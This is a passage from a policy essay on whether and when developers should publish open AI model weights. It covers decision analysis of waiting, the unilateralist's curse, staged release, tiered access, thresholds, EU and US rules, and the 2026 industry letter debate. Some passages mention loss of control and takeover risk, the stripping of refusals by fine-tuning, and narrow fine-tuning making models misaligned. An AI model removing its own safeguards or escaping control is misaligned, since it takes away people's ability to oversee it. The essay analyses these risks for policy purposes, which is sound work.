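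The first open model with a dangerous ability deserves the most attention because it ends the buffer, even if closed models have had that ability for months. For building browser attacks, that model was probably GLM-5.3. A model that only matches what people can already download ends no buffer, so its marginal risk may be small. Even after the first release, some attackers without a server may have to wait a bit longer for a model they can run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models within a year or less.

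Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always work. Several new threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. Like Alexander, Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument. People have long adapted to new weapons in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The arguments about buffers and foreshocks therefore apply to misuse and offer little reassurance about critical attempts that fail through loss of control.

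### What open weights add to defence, research and competition

Defenders can download the same models as attackers. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and that Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

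The largest known benefit to defenders came from a closed model, Mythos Preview, which Project Glasswing used. Open weights matter more to defenders who aren't selected for such a programme or who can't send confidential code to an outside server. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have one lasting advantage over attackers, which is better access to their own systems, so they can look for signs of trouble on a large scale. If defenders use this advantage well, they also raise the critical level T, because an AI system would have to be more capable to overpower them.

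The benefits to research are easier to demonstrate. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a full set of tests on its own servers. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, they could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Most of the evidence on how people remove safeguards, and on how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misaligned, comes from open models, because researchers could change the weights and publish the results. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Some research, though, also needs the training data.

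Open weights also give people a choice of supplier. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in chip rental, which a small company could avoid by starting from Meta's weights. The company can also decide what the model should refuse. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. A New Zealand broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them.

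The effect on concentration is more mixed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among chip suppliers. But wherever it is based, a developer of open weights has less power over its users than a hosted service does, because it can't cut off access to a copy they already have or raise its price.

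## Deciding whether to publish when the decision is final

A developer that publishes a model usually expects it to do more good than harm. If that expectation turns out to be wrong, the developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. A release of weights that looks worthwhile on average may therefore still be a mistake if the developer could have learned more by waiting.

### What waiting is worth

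In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it later, but flooding it is permanent. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own if the government may learn more in the meantime. This holds even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

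The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose a release is worth 10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and the developer puts the chance of danger at 5%. On average, publishing now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose the developer waits a year, which costs 2 if the model is safe, and by the end of the year it knows the truth. It publishes a safe model for a value of 8 and withholds a dangerous one for a value of 0. Waiting is worth

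0.95 × 8 = 7.6

The developer should therefore wait unless the delay would reduce the release's value by more than about 5.3, which is over half. But if it could recall a bad release at a loss of 10, publishing now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and waiting would only waste time. So a company could be right to launch a model as a hosted service today even if it should wait to publish the weights.

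Waiting is worth less if the developer learns little or a rival publishes first. Let q be the chance that a year's work reveals a danger that is really there, and r the chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the year. Waiting prevents the harm only if the developer finds the danger and no rival publishes, so its value is

2.6 + 5 × q × (1 − r)

| Chance of finding a real danger (q) | No rival release | 30% chance of a rival release | 60% chance of a rival release |
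|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Publishing now is worth 4.5, so a developer with a 70% chance of finding the danger and a 60% chance of a rival release should publish at once. But a possible rival release is probably a weaker reason to publish than it appears from the table. A developer's own release can prompt a rival's, and if a rival publishes a dangerous model six months later, defenders have had six more months to prepare.

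A loss of 100 is also far too small to represent a failed critical attempt. With a loss of 100,000, publishing immediately is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about one in 10,000, and no existing test can establish that. A year's delay wouldn't be enough either, unless the developer could bring the chance that low.

A developer learns very little by only withholding the weights for a year. It could learn more by offering the model as a monitored service, paying outsiders to attack it, and watching how much builders add to comparable open models.

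### One optimistic developer is enough

Several developers may face the same decision at about the same time, with similar models. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the group tends to act more often than it should. This happens even if every member is careful and well-meaning, because the one who judges the step most favourably takes it. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

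Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging its model as safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though each developer makes the right decision 90% of the time.

Real developers' judgements aren't independent, because they use many of the same tests. If all ten relied on one set of tests, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a dangerous release would fall to 10%. With three separate sets of tests among them, it would be about 27%. But when a shared test is wrong, all ten publish, and none has a reason to warn the others.

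Developers can also learn from each other's decisions. Suppose their tests pass 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If a developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 5%, and its own tests find nothing, it should lower that estimate to about 0.6%. If it then learns that two rivals tested equivalent models and both found them dangerous, it should raise the estimate to about 32%. This works only if rivals share their results. A rival that just keeps its weights private may be protecting its revenue, so its decision is much weaker evidence of danger.

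Watching rivals can also make matters worse. Once one developer has published, the other nine can compare their own models with the published one and conclude that releasing them would add little risk, so one misjudgement can lead to ten releases. Developers who expect a rival to publish soon also have less reason to wait.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should defer to the group's judgement, or to an institution that decides for all of them. If the ten developers published only when at least six judged the model safe, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. Shared tests would make the real risk much higher. Competitors are also unlikely to accept such a vote unless a government backs it.

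Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If ten regulators could each block a release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, they would block 65% of safe models.

### Releasing in stages

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. In November, OpenAI published the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

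The delay gave OpenAI time to learn, but it couldn't stop others from catching up. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because the full model seems to have caused little after its release. Releasing smaller versions first also helps only if they have the same dangers in a milder form. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, the earlier releases will make it look safer than it is.

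Thinking Machines proposes widening access to the model itself in stages. The developer could begin with monitored hosted access, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, or give it early to vetted defenders, and at each stage choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer would have to move through the stages quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful because the developer can see what customers do to the model and stop them. However, criminals would probably avoid a monitored service, so the developer is likely to learn more about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

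*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access to AI models. Most models could stay fully open. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for medical records from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

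Vetted institutions that download a model's weights can still leak them. If 200 institutions hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%. With 20 institutions, it is about 18%. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within days of going to approved researchers. Vetting may delay a leak, but only the sandbox lets the developer withdraw the model later.

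Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, which regulators would administer because developers have an interest in the outcome. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to register for stronger ones, and nobody could download frontier models. A model's capability, autonomy, field of use and purpose would each indicate a tier, and the model would go into the highest of these. If someone had shown that a model's safeguards could be removed, the model would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. That rule would affect nearly every capable open model, since nobody has built a safeguard that survives determined tampering.

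### Thresholds and tests on modified versions

Any tiered scheme needs a way to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Many large developers have published policies committing them to stronger precautions when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Zhang notes that these commitments are largely untested and that developers may not keep them under pressure. Governments have recognised that holding back weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

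Each company also sets its own threshold. In 2025 Anthropic took extra precautions with its closed model Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure whether a model could help make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but no common standard required anyone to check whether it was.

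Regulators often base thresholds on training computation because they can measure it before anybody runs the model. Under the EU's AI Act, they presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. By the earlier estimate, Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a slightly more efficient training method would have put an equally capable model below the threshold. Toh and Jain therefore recommend using computation only to set a minimum tier, and using tests of dangerous abilities to determine whether a model belongs in a higher one.

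Those tests should cover modified versions too, since someone will modify the published model. A developer that tests only the original may find little danger because the model refuses to answer, which makes q in the earlier formula very low. Fine-tuning the model to comply, giving it good tools and testing it again would raise q considerably. Zhang wants developers to record their assumptions about attackers before they run the tests, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's design. That would prevent a developer from deciding, after seeing a worrying score, that no realistic attacker would have the skill or money to reproduce it.

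### What the EU and the United States require

In the EU, developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the most serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Less powerful open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, its drafters accept that developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, and therefore stress safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

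The EU's rules apply to few of those who modify models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treated someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes took more than about a third of the original training computation. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 would easily pass that threshold. Almost every other fine-tuner would fall far below it, including someone who removes a model's refusals in a few minutes. The Commission had good reason not to burden a law firm that trains a model on its own contracts, but a threshold based on computation can't distinguish that firm from someone who strips out safeguards.

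US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary testing, though California requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of advanced models before release. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that companies don't have to share information about their latest models.

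In August the White House showed companies its testing framework. The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials could include open models later.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption because open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties. They do, but this seems a better argument for testing open models first than for the exemption. The government can shut down a hosted model after launch, as it did with Fable 5, but it can act effectively on an open model only before release.

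Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stay about five months behind closed ones, people could download a model as capable as today's best closed one about a year before those measures began.

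Courts might limit a licensing system on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution and advises lawmakers to include free-speech protections either way.

### Hosting rules and export controls

Governments can also regulate how people copy and run models. They could require the main hosting sites to ask for test results before listing a very capable model, and require cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents a large cluster. The hosting rule would have the same limits as a takedown, since determined people would find the weights elsewhere. The cloud rule might help more against loss of control than against misuse, which often takes far less computation.

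A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) recommends finding out which models American organisations are running. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. They warn that models will be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. An inventory would help legitimate companies respond when somebody finds a flaw in a base model, but it wouldn't find people who hide what they run.

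Export controls can apply to chips or to weights. Controls on chips make it harder for a foreign developer to train a dangerous model, so they work before there is anything to publish. They also limit how many copies of a model people can run. Controls on weights work only while the weights are private. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

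According to The Next Web, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. It applied to hosted models, which a developer can withdraw. To use the same power on an open model, the Commerce Department would have to act before publication, so it would need to know in advance what the model could do. The voluntary framework doesn't give it that information.

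The Chinese government could also restrict releases before publication. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) wrote in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had called for both in a July speech, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

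If Chinese officials had to approve each release, they could stop a dangerous model before it was released, which is the only time stopping it would work. Their criteria would determine how much this lowered the risk. They might approve a dangerous model because it would spread Chinese technology, or block a harmless one to keep a commercial advantage.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's statement

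On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend but Anthropic did not. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

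The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But in the later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they conclude that prohibition would be the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent researchers will find flaws a single company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates a small number of points where failure would affect everyone. They also want governments to protect the legitimate use of one model's output to train another.

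The weakest part of the letter is its request that protections be tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible when people can undo a mistake, but a model's harm may be demonstrated only after its weights are permanently available. A government that followed the rule could then protect people only from later releases. The signatories also don't name a level of capability at which a developer should keep its weights private.

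Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing anything.

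Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some areas and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. He would require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would also restrict chip sales to China and act against the large-scale copying of closed models' abilities.

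His statement doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If the developer may not publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on some open models, though a much narrower one than the signatories feared. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Anthropic's position ambiguous for a similar reason, since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

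Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they too sell mostly closed models, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain who supported it.

### The case against restriction

Restrictions would leave more power with the few companies and governments that control the strongest models. Alexander expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but he takes this concern seriously. He points out that users can only really own a model they have downloaded. If people come to depend on AI for their work and their dealings with the state, a company that can change or withdraw their model will have considerable power over them. A government could pressure a handful of companies much more easily than thousands of independent users.

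Concentration can be hard to reverse too, so Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't always favour restriction. If small developers go out of business while they wait for permission, lifting the rule later may not bring them back. The loss from waiting would then be well above the 2 in the example, and if it were more than about 5.3, it would be better to publish at once. This is a strong reason to leave developers alone when their models are far below the critical level, but a much weaker reason to publish a model that might be above it, because the possible loss from publishing is much larger.

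Restrictions also fall mainly on people who obey them. The Next Web argues that both the June order and proposals to limit open weights leave the capability available, but not to those who follow the rules. This argument is convincing for a model that only matches what anyone can already download, but less so for a model well ahead of the others, because criminals can't download weights that nobody has published or stolen.

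The most capable open models mostly come from China, where American rules don't apply. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A limit on American releases would not have prevented those breaches. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will leave the field to China. The two House committees also want an American alternative to Chinese models. Such a policy might give users safer models to choose from, but it would also increase the number of developers who could publish a dangerous one by mistake.

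So far Washington has mostly avoided banning Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of government purchasing bans, technical defences against copying and support for American competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models, as for any others. That would be fairer than a ban based on nationality, but a developer outside American jurisdiction could still publish a model without testing it.

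For this reason Amodei thinks testing would have to be global and include China. He considers limited cooperation possible, at least against biological weapons made with AI, because China has an interest in preventing them too. An agreement could be useful without stopping every dangerous release. In the earlier example, a developer with a 70% chance of finding a danger should publish at once if there is a 60% chance that a rival will publish first. If an agreement cut that chance to 30%, the value of waiting would rise from 4.0 to 5.1, and the developer should wait.
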